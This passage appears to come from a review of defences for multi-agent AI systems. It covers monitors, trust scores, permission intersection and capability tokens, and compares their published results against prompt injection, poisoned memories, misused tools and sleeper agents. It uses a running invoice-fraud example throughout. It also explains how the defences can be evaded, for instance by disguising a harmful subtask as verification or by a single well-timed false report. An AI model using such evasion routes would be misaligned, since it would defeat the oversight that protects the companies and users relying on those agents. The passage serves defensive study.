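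Pan and colleagues tested both detectors with attackers that had altered instructions, misused tools or false memories. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary agent. Guessing would give 50%. G-Safeguard reached 95% to 100%, and XG-Guard, without any labelled attacks, reached 87% to nearly 100%. (The text claims over 90% in every setting, but two of the 24 published results are lower.)

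The AUC doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on how high a score has to be before the software acts. In these tests, the software always flagged the three highest-scoring agents. That suits a test with three attackers, but when there is no attack it would cut off three innocent agents.

XG-Guard would also struggle with the invoice fraud. A report with a thief's account number doesn't stray from the theme, because the rest of the conversation is also about an invoice. In the published examples, XG-Guard highlights phrases such as a request to find someone's personal details, but the fraudulent email could work without any such phrase.

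### Separating attackers from the agents they infect

If an honest agent believes an attacker, it may repeat the attacker's claims. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent infected, meaning that it isn't under the attacker's direct control and gives a good answer at first but a bad one later. A preliminary test in the paper compared stopping only the attackers with also treating the infected agents. When the infected agents were left untreated, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools.

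INFA-Guard estimates the probability that an agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected, based on the agent's latest message, how that message differs from the previous one, and the average of all its messages so far. Infection must come from another agent, so if an agent seems infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, INFA-Guard either clears the agent or reassesses the neighbours.

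It then has a language model correct the infected agents' replies, and replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be one, including that agent's role, memory and tools. This is fine when all the agents do the same job, but it could be disastrous at the invoice company. If INFA-Guard flagged the invoice reader as an attacker and found the payments agent least suspicious, a copy of the payments agent, with access to the bank, would read strangers' email.

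In tests with GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, compared with 13.1% for G-Safeguard. It reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 38.3% to 6.1%, compared with 18.0% for G-Safeguard. Attacks that altered instructions on maths questions succeeded 6.7% of the time with either defence. These figures combine the detector's accuracy with the effect of the repairs, so they don't show how often INFA-Guard flags an honest agent.

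### Simulating a message before delivery

The other detectors act after an agent has written something harmful, and by then another agent may have acted on it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check each message before its recipient reads it:

1. SAIGuard represents every agent's role, memory, tools and history as a vector, and adds the new message to the recipient's vector.
2. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the group, with one layer for each round of communication. The agents themselves don't run.
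3. Another part of the model, which has seen only normal traffic, tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole group. It should do this badly when the state is unusual.
4. If any reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SAIGuard blocks a message from outside, or asks an agent inside the group to write its message again.

The threshold is the median error in normal traffic plus 3 × 1.4826 × MAD, where MAD is the median distance of those errors from their median. For example, if normal errors had a median of 0.10 and a MAD of 0.01, the threshold would be about 0.144.

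SAIGuard checks the whole group of agents because small changes to individual agents can add up. In a pilot with six, a tool attack changed no single agent's state by more than 3.00%, but it changed the combined state by 51.78%.

Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with earlier defences in groups of eight agents with three attacks. These are the average rates of attack success:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
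|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions | 19.26% | 9.38% | 9.06% | 8.49% |
| Misused tools | 54.06% | 18.09% | 17.51% | 9.62% |
| False memories | 51.16% | 39.65% | 38.99% | 3.36% |
| Messages changed in transit | 13.99% | 2.32% | 0.46% | 0.00% |

On the false-memory attacks, SAIGuard caught 99.01% of the harmful messages, and 98.36% of the messages it flagged were harmful.

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when they use the same model and attack collection. With G-Safeguard running on GPT-4o-mini, false-memory attacks succeeded 4% to 6% of the time in Pan and colleagues' tests, 18% in the INFA-Guard tests and about 40% in the SAIGuard tests. The teams may have set up the attacks or counted successes differently.

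None of the main results for these four detectors compares agents with different privileges. Shi and colleagues count a maths question as solved if at least half of the agents answer it correctly. This measure makes sense when all agents have equal privileges, but not for a company where only one agent can send money. The tests therefore show how well the detectors protect a group's shared answer, but not whether they would stop a low-trust agent from steering a privileged one.

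### Five bad messages in 10,000

Attacks are common in these tests and rare in ordinary work, which makes a large difference to how useful an alert is. Suppose a company's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day and five of them are steering messages. A detector catches 95% of those five and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On an average day, it would produce these results:

| | Steering messages | Ordinary messages | Total |
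|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.75 | 199.9 | about 205 |
| Not flagged | 0.25 | 9,795.1 | about 9,795 |

Only about 5 of the 205 alerts are real. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take someone almost seven hours a day. If the software automatically cut off the sender after each alert, it would do so wrongly about 200 times a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 ordinary messages.

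SAIGuard's 98.36% also depends on how common attacks are. If three in eight test messages were harmful, as in the default setup, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, with five steering messages among 10,000 a day, SAIGuard would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 5% of its alerts would be real. CASPIAN's many false alarms have the same cause.

A company can improve these numbers without a better detector by checking fewer messages. If the record of message flows shows that only 200 of the 10,000 messages have a path to a payment, and those 200 include all five steering messages, the original detector would raise about nine alerts a day, four of them false, which a person could easily review.

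### Trust as a running score

Since a single alert may be wrong, some systems add up the evidence about each agent over time. A common method uses the Beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about a probability, in this case the probability that an agent will behave safely. It has two parameters. Safe behaviour adds to *α* and unsafe behaviour adds to *β*. The agent's trust score is the mean of the distribution:

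*T* = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score against sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger makes them harmful. A safe interaction adds *w* to *α*, and an unsafe one adds *w* × *Ψ* to *β*. The weight *w* is higher for critical tasks, and the penalty *Ψ* is much larger than 1, so an agent loses trust faster than it gains it.

The following example uses invented values of *w* = 1 and *Ψ* = 10. The agent starts with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, which gives a trust score of 1.0. DynaTrust removes the agent if its score falls below 0.3.

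| Safe interactions before the first violation | Trust after one violation | Violations in a row before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 49 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 499 | 0.98 | 117 |

The rule penalizes new agents heavily and agents with a long record very little. One malicious action can make trust collapse quickly, as Li and colleagues write, but under their formula this happens only if the agent has a short record or the penalty is very large.

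Besides scoring agents, DynaTrust checks every instruction that one agent sends another. A small language model first lets through the instructions that are clearly harmless. The rest go to a jury of agents with relevant roles and high trust scores. Each juror votes on whether the instruction is harmful, and DynaTrust weights the vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence. The jury can block an instruction even if the sender's score is high, and its verdict then changes that score. DynaTrust replaces any agent it removes with a replica that has a clean memory.

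The team mixed ordinary programming tasks with attacks at a ratio of five to one:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 85.4% | None |
| Remove an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Removing agents immediately stopped slightly more attacks, but it also stopped a lot of useful work, which is a good argument for waiting. But waiting can leave a compromised agent active longer. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper agent's trust dropped sharply after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered, and DynaTrust did not remove the agent until turn 69.

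Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest, and that the votes add delay and cost.

### When more trust means more exposure

Trust also affects what agents tell one another. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, paired an agent that held secrets, such as salaries or access codes, with one that needed help. A project manager, for example, might need a team's total payroll for a budget, but not each person's salary. Across 19 scenarios and 1,488 conversations, the team set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They then counted how often it revealed more than the task required. These are the results in AgentScope, their main test framework:

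| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |

The trust that helps agents cooperate also exposes them, which Xu and colleagues call the trust–vulnerability paradox. Their results show this exposure clearly, but part of it follows from the experiment's design, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave.

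The evidence that trust is beneficial is weaker. The paper reports that Llama-3-8B became more successful at its tasks as trust rose, but the success rates it gives are 5%, 22% and 71%, the same as the over-exposure rates. The chart it cites for them also plots over-exposure.

This experiment comes closest so far to testing whether an agent's opinion of the sender changes what it does. The two agents also had unequal access, since one held secrets the other lacked. But it measured what the agent revealed, with all tools switched off, so the results don't show whether higher trust would make an agent more likely to send money.

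Two defences reduced Llama's exposure rate at high trust but raised it at low trust. Splitting each secret among several agents cut the high-trust rate from 71% to 38% but raised the low-trust rate from 5% to 15%. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra messages that splitting requires, which count as slight exposure under their strict measure. Adding a guardian agent to check disclosures cut the high-trust rate to 36% and raised the low-trust rate only to 9%.

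### Tying permissions to the score

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, claim to resolve the paradox. They argue that a single score, like DynaTrust's, can't identify an agent that is cooperative but wrong. Their controller therefore keeps separate scores for whether an agent makes reliable statements, cooperates, keeps to its role, is accountable to others, and follows the organisation's rules.

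Each score is the mean of a Beta distribution, as in DynaTrust, but old evidence gradually loses weight, so a long record can't protect an agent forever. If an agent passes a share *ρ* of its checks and each failure counts *ω* times as much as a success, its score settles at

*T\** = *ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*))

With *ω* = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

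A low score for reliability also reduces the scores that depend on it. If an agent scores 0.80 for cooperation but 0.13 for reliability, and the designer has made cooperation fully dependent on reliability, its effective cooperation score is 0.80 × 0.13, or about 0.10. The controller then combines the five effective scores into an average that stays close to the lowest one. With equal weights and the setting used in the paper's simulation, the average can't exceed the lowest score by more than about 31%, however high the other four are.

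Each permission requires a minimum combined score and can also set minimums for individual scores. The controller recalculates all the scores at every step, so an agent loses a permission as soon as one falls below a required minimum.

Nipu and colleagues tested this in a numerical simulation of one agent, without any language models. At step 80, the agent's reliability dropped from about 0.9 to 0.3 while its behaviour stayed agreeable. The controller withdrew the agent's high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later. The published results don't show how often an honest agent would lose a permission, which matters because the controller reacts so quickly.

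### Good behaviour until the decisive message

Suppose the invoice reader has reported 499 invoices correctly when the bogus email arrives. In the DynaTrust example, the reader's trust score is still 1.0, and even if DynaTrust recognised the false report as a violation, the score would fall only to 0.98. DynaTrust screens even agents with high scores, so it could still block the report. But the screening model looks for harmful instructions, and a new account number is an ordinary part of an invoice report.

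Trust-Gated Capability Control would do better against an agent that keeps making mistakes, but not against a single false report. With the simulation's values, one failed check would lower a reliability score of 0.75 to about 0.72. Nipu and colleagues respond to the sleeper agent problem by arguing that agreeable behaviour can't make up for poor reliability. Their proof supports this, but it assumes that reliability has already fallen, and their simulated agent keeps failing most of its checks after it turns.

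The controller also needs a check that detects the failure. For the account number, that means comparing it with the supplier register. If this happens before the payment, the trust score is unnecessary. If it happens only afterwards, withdrawing the agent's permissions could prevent a second theft but wouldn't recover the 8,400 euros. The controller would also have to withdraw the right permissions, since the payments agent sends the money and the reader only reports. If the reader has delegated a task, the company must also revoke the authority that came with it.

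Replacing the reader with a replica that has a clean memory wouldn't help either, because the replica would open the same email and report the same false account number. Trust scores, like the track records that Zhou, Song and colleagues tested, are more useful against an agent that is bad at its job. If that agent's score fell, the company could check more of its reports before relying on them.

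## Permissions and delegation: whose authority a request carries

A trust score restricts an agent only after it has misbehaved. A company can also set limits in advance by deciding whose permissions count when a privileged agent acts on another agent's message. If only the privileged agent's permissions count, anyone who can influence it can use them, as a user at Tymshare used the compiler's. Researchers have proposed counting only the permissions that both agents hold, or making each request carry authority from the person who started it.

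### Counting only shared permissions

Android phones had this problem long before AI agents did. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when an app without a permission asks an app that has it to act on its behalf. Users approved each app's permissions when they installed it, but apps could also send one another messages. An app without permission to send texts might therefore get another app to send one without the user's agreement.

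The team surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 of them (37%) held sensitive permissions and had a component that any other app could contact, which made them vulnerable in principle. The team then looked more closely at the 16 apps that came with Android 2.2. Eleven were at risk, and the researchers built working attacks on five of those, using 15 flaws. For example, the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a message from its own buttons, but it accepted the same message from any app.

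Felt and colleagues' defence is called IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication, the exchange of messages between programs. When an app *R* sends a message to an app *D* at time *t*, the phone reduces *D*'s permissions to those that both apps hold:

*P<sub>t</sub>*(*D*) = *P<sub>t−1</sub>*(*D*) ∩ *P<sub>t−1</sub>*(*R*)

*R* keeps its own permissions, which already reflect any messages it has received, so an app can't get around the rule by relaying its request through other apps. IPC Inspection works much like Biba's low-water mark, with a set of permissions in place of an integrity level.

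A request that reduces an app's permissions could disable the app for everything else, so the phone starts a new copy of the app for each such request, and only that copy loses permissions. Some apps, such as a music player that keeps track of a playlist, can't run as several copies, but they can refuse messages from apps with fewer permissions.

IPC Inspection blocked all the attacks the team had built, but it would also have made some honest apps ask for more permissions. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner app to identify the bottle. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud would have needed camera permission, although it never operated the camera itself. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 offered services to other apps or used services from them, so their developers might have had to make similar changes.

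### Shared permissions and the invoice fraud

In the invoice company, only the payments agent may use the bank account. When the coordinator sends it a task, IPC Inspection reduces the payments agent's permissions to those both agents share, so it can no longer pay anyone. This stops the theft, but it also stops every legitimate payment, as Biba's rule did.

The company could give the coordinator permission to pay, just as Beer Cloud would have needed permission to use the camera. The result then depends on whether IPC Inspection treats the reader's report as a new message or as a reply. If it is a new message, the coordinator drops to the reader's permissions, and all payments based on the email stop again. If it is a reply to the coordinator's request, the coordinator keeps its permissions and the thief gets paid.

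Felt and colleagues accepted the risk of malicious replies because otherwise an app with many permissions couldn't use an answer from an app with few, and because they thought attacks through replies would be uncommon. That was reasonable for phones in 2011, but it doesn't suit AI agents, because an orchestrator spends most of its time asking sub-agents for information and acting on their reports. Triedman and colleagues' fake error message reached the orchestrator in one of these reports.

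An older method, history-based access control, does reduce permissions after a reply, but lets the program restore them once it has checked the reply, which resembles endorsement. Felt and colleagues left out this restoring step because developers might simply restore the permissions whenever something failed.

Another weakness is that the rule applies only to messages the phone's software recognises as messages. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012) points out that apps could communicate through files or local network connections, which bypassed the software that checked permissions. Google's triage agent likewise reached the maintainers' agent through a public comment. An app could also save a request and carry it out later with its full permissions. Felt and colleagues expected this to be rare, but agents that share notes routinely do something similar.

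### Sending authority with the request

IPC Inspection depends on what the sender may do in general. A capability token is a credential that names the actions its holder may take and under what limits, much like Hardy's capability for a single file. To pay invoice 114, the clerk could issue a token with these limits:

| Detail | Limit |
|---|---|
| Action | One bank transfer, for invoice 114 |
| Amount | Up to 10,000 euros |
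| Destination | The supplier's account in the register |
| Expiry | 17:00 today |

The clerk gives the token to the coordinator, which passes it to the payments agent. The payments agent then presents it to the bank transfer tool, where software compares the proposed transfer with the limits. If the payments agent tries to pay the thief's account, the software refuses because that account isn't in the register. The agent can still pay 8,400 euros to the real supplier.

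The token therefore separates the amount from the account, which permission intersection can't do. It also lets software check the authority condition for steering.

Felt and colleagues decided against capabilities for Android because a badly written app could use its own capabilities instead of the requester's. The payments agent could make the same mistake if it also had a general login to the bank. The token protects the company only if the transfer tool refuses every payment without one.

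The clerk also has to know what to authorise, but at 09:00, when the clerk asks the agents to pay the morning's invoices, nobody has opened the email, so nobody can name invoice 114. The clerk could wait for the reader's report and approve each invoice, which takes time. Or the clerk could issue a broader token at 09:00, covering any supplier in the register up to a limit on the day's total. That token would still protect the destination accounts, but a fake invoice in a real supplier's name could use up part of that limit.

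### How a token stays narrow

Each agent that passes on a token can narrow what the token permits, which is called attenuation. The next agent must not be able to undo this narrowing. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token called a macaroon that uses a chain of short codes to enforce this.

The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier for the token, and computes a code from them. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, called a caveat, and compute a new code from the previous one:

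*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s<sub>i</sub>* = HMAC(*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, caveat *i*)

HMAC combines a key with a text to produce a code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code. The holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and the latest code, but not the earlier codes.

Suppose the coordinator adds a caveat that lowers the limit from 10,000 to 8,400 euros. To remove the caveat, the payments agent would need the previous code, which it can't recover from the new one. When the payments agent uses the token, the issuer recomputes the whole chain from *k* and checks that the last code matches. It also checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

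Only someone with the secret key can check a macaroon. Biscuits, a later kind of token, use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one. This is useful when several companies or departments run the tools. As with macaroons, each holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

Attenuation prevents an agent from gaining authority, but the agent can still lose authority it needs. If planted text persuades the coordinator to add an 84-euro limit to the payments agent's token, the supplier doesn't get paid, which can also be steering. The coordinator also keeps its original token, so narrowing the payments agent's copy doesn't limit the coordinator.

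### Checking every step of the chain

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply these ideas to language-model agents. Their system, AgentCap, sits between the agents and their tools and issues a short-lived, signed token for each action it approves. An agent can pass its token to another agent only if the new token satisfies all of these conditions:

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

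Here *a* is the action, *r* is the resource it affects, *b* is the number of calls the token allows, *e* is the expiry time and *d* is how many more times agents may pass the authority on. Primed symbols belong to the new token. Each delegation must lower *d*, so no chain of delegations can go on forever.

Before a tool runs, AgentCap checks the chain of tokens from the acting agent's token back to the one the system first issued. At each step, it checks the token's signature, compares its limits with those of its parent, and makes sure that nobody has revoked it. Because AgentCap repeats these checks for every call, revoking one token also disables every token that agents derived from it.

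These rules are less flexible than those for the invoice token. The action and resource must stay the same, so the coordinator couldn't turn a token for all supplier payments into one for invoice 114. The limit *b* counts calls, not euros. AgentCap protects the destination with a separate check on where the account number came from. A policy can require a payment's recipient to appear in the user's request or another trusted source, and AgentCap then rejects one that appears only in an email. This is a simple form of the trust labels in FIDES and CaMeL, so AgentCap's results don't come from tokens alone.

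Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with these results:

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
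| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | −5.9 points |

The loss of useful work on AgentDojo is small compared with what FIDES and SPA lost in their own tests. One reason may be that Suresh and Gao wrote the policies using descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. They fixed the policies before running the tests and included no rules against particular attacks. That is fair, but a company rarely has a complete list of what its users will ask for. Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once.

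Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that nobody had labelled. Others aimed only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

The benchmarks don't test delegation between agents. Suresh and Gao tested it in small scenarios of their own, where AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level delegation chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

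AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which by default starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% each time AgentCap denies a request. The published banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. If a company used both settings, one refused payment would lower the agent's score to 0.56 and block its next payment, even a legitimate one. Two more refusals would lower the score to about 0.27, and AgentCap would then revoke all the agent's tokens and isolate it. An attacker whose bogus invoices were refused might therefore still stop the company from paying its suppliers.

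### Recording a chain without narrowing it

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user at another service without the user's password. An extension called token exchange lets a service swap the token it received for a new one. The new token can contain an "act" claim that names the party now acting for the user. Further "act" claims nested inside it can name the parties that acted earlier. For example, the payments agent's token could show that the agent is acting for the clerk and that the coordinator gave it the task.

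Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that this records the chain but doesn't narrow the authority at each step. A server may issue a narrower token during the exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to. The standard also requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. If the clerk's token allows payments to any account, the payments agent's token can allow them too, while accurately recording how the agent got that authority.

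The invoice reader doesn't appear in the record because it only supplied text and never gave the payments agent any authority. This is why Surapani and colleagues keep the delegation graph separate from the provenance graph. An investigator with only the "act" claims would see the clerk, the coordinator and the payments agent, but no sign that a stranger's email was involved.

### Permitted actions that are dangerous together

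Muruaga's own system, the Agentic Principal Chain, narrows authority at each step and limits how agents can combine permitted actions. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email outside the company can leak the files without exceeding either permission.

Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*C*), and the combinations of actions it may not take (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

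(*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

The rule can only remove permissions from the agent and add to its list of forbidden combinations. It compares the agent with whoever delegated the task to it, whereas IPC Inspection compares it with everyone who sends it a message. A report from the invoice reader wouldn't reduce the coordinator's scope. But the coordinator would need permission to pay before it could pass that permission on, so the company has to trust it with payments to some extent.

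The system remembers which types of action the agents have already taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It can also forbid sequences of more than two actions. In one of Muruaga's attacks, an agent reads confidential data, writes it somewhere else and then sends it through an internal channel. No pair of those actions was forbidden, but the system blocked the sequence.

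To test the system without depending on how well a model resists manipulation, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, after the agent's first legitimate call. These are the results across 609 pairs of a user task and an attack:

| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the tasks | 0% |
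| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In separate tests with normal agents, the system lowered the completion rate for user tasks by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person who approved high-impact actions.

The protection against combinations depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. On InjecAgent, the system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. The system was also much weaker against attacks that needed only one permitted action. Of the 510 InjecAgent attacks that aimed to cause direct harm, 60.4% succeeded. Muruaga acknowledges that the system isn't designed to stop such attacks, because it checks the type of action and not whether the details are right.

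The invoice fraud is an attack of this kind. Forbidding payments after an agent has read outside email would again block every emailed invoice. The company could approve that combination in advance for invoice work, but the system would then allow a transfer to the thief, because it is the same type of action as a legitimate payment. The company would still need to check the account number.

The system's memory also lasts for only one session, so an agent could read a confidential file in one session and send it out in the next. Muruaga confirmed that the system allows this.

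### Comparing the task with the user's goal

Another approach is to check what a task is for before giving an agent any authority to do it. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes such a system for US government agencies. It is unrelated to the 2025 monitor of the same name.

In Patil's system, an agent that wants to delegate has to ask a central service for a token. The service checks that the new agent's permissions are no wider than the old agent's, then compares the description of the subtask with the user's original goal in three steps:

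1. It rejects descriptions that contain words from a list of warning signs, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal.
3. If the model finds a contradiction but the description includes ordinary work words, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no warning words, the service lets it through anyway.

The last step reduces false alarms, because the model tends to mistake a change of topic for a contradiction. But an attacker who knows about this step could describe a harmful task as verification.

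Even after the service issues a token, the agent using it may call only functions on a fixed list and return only certain types of output. In one example, an agent that handles disability benefits delegates a search of medical records to a second agent. The second agent can run the search, but the system blocks it from sending the records outside or returning a demographic profile.

Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks. It caught every attack and raised no false alarms. However, Patil designed both the system and the attacks, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. The fixed lists of functions and outputs caught all 150 attacks on their own, so the comparison with the user's goal helped only by stopping some of them earlier, before the agent received a token.

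On its own, the comparison caught 20 of the 150 attacks. When Patil reworded attacks to sound harmless, it caught 3 of 23. Training the small model on 190 examples of government work raised its detection rate to 88.3% in cross-validation, where each example is tested on a model that didn't train on it. The main results also give 88.3% for the 150 attacks, but that can't be the share of those attacks caught, since 132 would be 88.0% and 133 would be 88.7%.

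Some task descriptions contain too little information for anyone to judge them. One of Patil's examples is a task to compile data about veterans for partner organisations, which could mean offering the veterans support or selling their details to insurers. "Pay invoice 114 to the supplier's new account" has the same problem. It fits the clerk's goal, but whether it is theft depends on who owns the account.

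### Withdrawing authority

Short expiry times limit how long a stolen or misused token is useful, but sometimes a company needs to cancel one at once. If it cancels the coordinator's token, it should also cancel those the coordinator passed on, as AgentCap does. Patil's service marks the cancelled token and all its descendants as revoked, but how soon this takes effect depends on the risk:

| Risk of the action | When the system checks for revocation | What can happen in the meantime |
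|---|---|---|
| High, such as deleting records or sending them outside | Before every action | No further high-risk actions |
| Medium, such as reading personal data | At regular intervals | Actions continue until the next check |
| Low, such as reading public data | Only in later audits | Actions continue until someone notices |

Checking before every action is the obvious choice for payments, since the check takes far less time than the transfer.

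Cancelling a token is also a blunt response to a warning that may be false. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose leaving the token valid while restricting what its holder can do with it for now. They distinguish the authority that an agent has received, *D<sub>i</sub>*, from the authority it can currently use, *E<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), which can never be larger:

*E<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ⊆ *D<sub>i</sub>*

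(Their *D<sub>i</sub>* is an agent's permissions, not the set *D* in the definition of steering.)

Suppose a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C, and C is allowed to read and write records. If a security tool then reports a problem with A, Agent-ZTA can let C keep reading but stop it from writing, even though nothing is wrong with C or its token. Restrictions can also go up the chain, so if C takes in malicious text, Agent-ZTA can restrict B's work on the same task without affecting B's other tasks. In serious cases, it puts the whole branch of work into a "jail" mode with very few permissions. If information it needs about an agent is missing or out of date, it blocks the action.

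In principle, this avoids the worst effect of the low-water mark, where one email blocked the rent as well as the invoice. But it may not stop the invoice fraud. The reader and the payments agent both receive tasks from the coordinator, so neither is above the other in the chain. A warning about the reader would affect the payment only if the company had defined the branch as the whole job of paying that invoice. If it defined each sub-agent's task as a separate branch, Agent-ZTA could restrict the reader and still let the payments agent send the money.

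Agent-ZTA also relies on other tools to detect problems and warn it, such as the detectors that look for compromised agents. Restricting one branch does less damage than removing an agent, but frequent false alarms would still interrupt a lot of work. Khan and Syed present worked examples but no experiments, so it is unclear how the system would perform in practice.

### Steering within the limits

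A valid token shows that someone granted a certain authority and that nobody has widened it since, but not that the user wanted a particular use of it. In AgentCap, for example, each request includes a declared purpose, such as paying a bill, but the model itself supplies it. Suresh and Gao use the purpose only to tie the token to one of the uses that the policy already allows, not as evidence of good behaviour.

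The more specific a token's limits are, the less room they leave for steering. With the token for invoice 114, an outsider can affect the amount, up to 10,000 euros, and not much else. But if an agent has a token to update support tickets, a customer's message could persuade it to close another customer's complaint or move the sender to the front of the queue. The token allows both actions, and no agent in the chain has gained any authority. Whether these actions count as steering depends on who may decide a ticket's priority, which the token doesn't specify.

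The limits must also come from a source the attacker can't influence. If the coordinator reads the email and then requests a token to pay the new account, a service that grants every request will issue a valid token for the theft. The rule about which accounts can be paid has to come from the clerk or a fixed policy. For open-ended work, where nobody can write precise limits in advance, the rerun test is probably more useful than another check of the token.

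### Passing on responsibility

Tomašev and colleagues (2026) treat delegation between AI agents as a transfer of responsibility as well as permission. On this view, giving the payments agent a token is only part of delegating the payment. Someone also has to take responsibility for making sure the money goes to the right place.

In the invoice fraud, every agent could do its own job correctly without anyone checking the supplier's account. The company could make the payments agent responsible for comparing each account with the register, and the accounts department responsible for phoning the supplier about any difference. Assigning responsibility clearly might also have helped in Triedman and colleagues' tests, where a coding agent's warning had no effect.

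The clerk and the company remain responsible for the payment, however many agents help to make it. Agents can pass a permission token along until only the last one uses it, but they can't repay 8,400 euros or answer to an auditor. The clerk and the company therefore have a good reason to keep the chain short and the limits specific.

### Standards for agent identity

Tokens work between organisations only if everyone agrees what they mean, and the standards for this are still incomplete. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, through which it asked for guidance on securing autonomous agents. According to Patil, NIST was still collecting public comments in April.

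Patil matched 20 controls from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, to the steps of delegation. For example, the least-privilege control becomes a rule that each agent gets only the permissions its subtask needs. The mapping may help government agencies that already have to follow the catalogue, but it is Patil's interpretation and not official guidance.

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the OAuth standards, including token exchange. People have submitted proposals there to adapt OAuth to agents, but these began as Internet-Drafts, which aren't standards. The Model Context Protocol also uses OAuth. Its November 2025 authorization rules cover access to a server and whether a token was meant for that server, but Suresh and Gao note that the rules don't standardise checks on the purpose of each call, where its arguments came from or which permissions an agent must not combine.

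A company can therefore use existing standards to identify an agent and the person it acts for, but it has to build most of the narrower limits itself. Many companies don't yet identify their agents this way. Patil cites a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in which only 23% reported a formal strategy for agent identity, and 18% were confident their current systems could manage it.

Delegation between companies is harder still. If the supplier's own agent sent the invoice, it would need to prove who had authorised a change of bank account, in a form the buyer's software could interpret. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately managed systems to future work. Until companies can exchange such proofs, phoning the supplier remains a sensible check.
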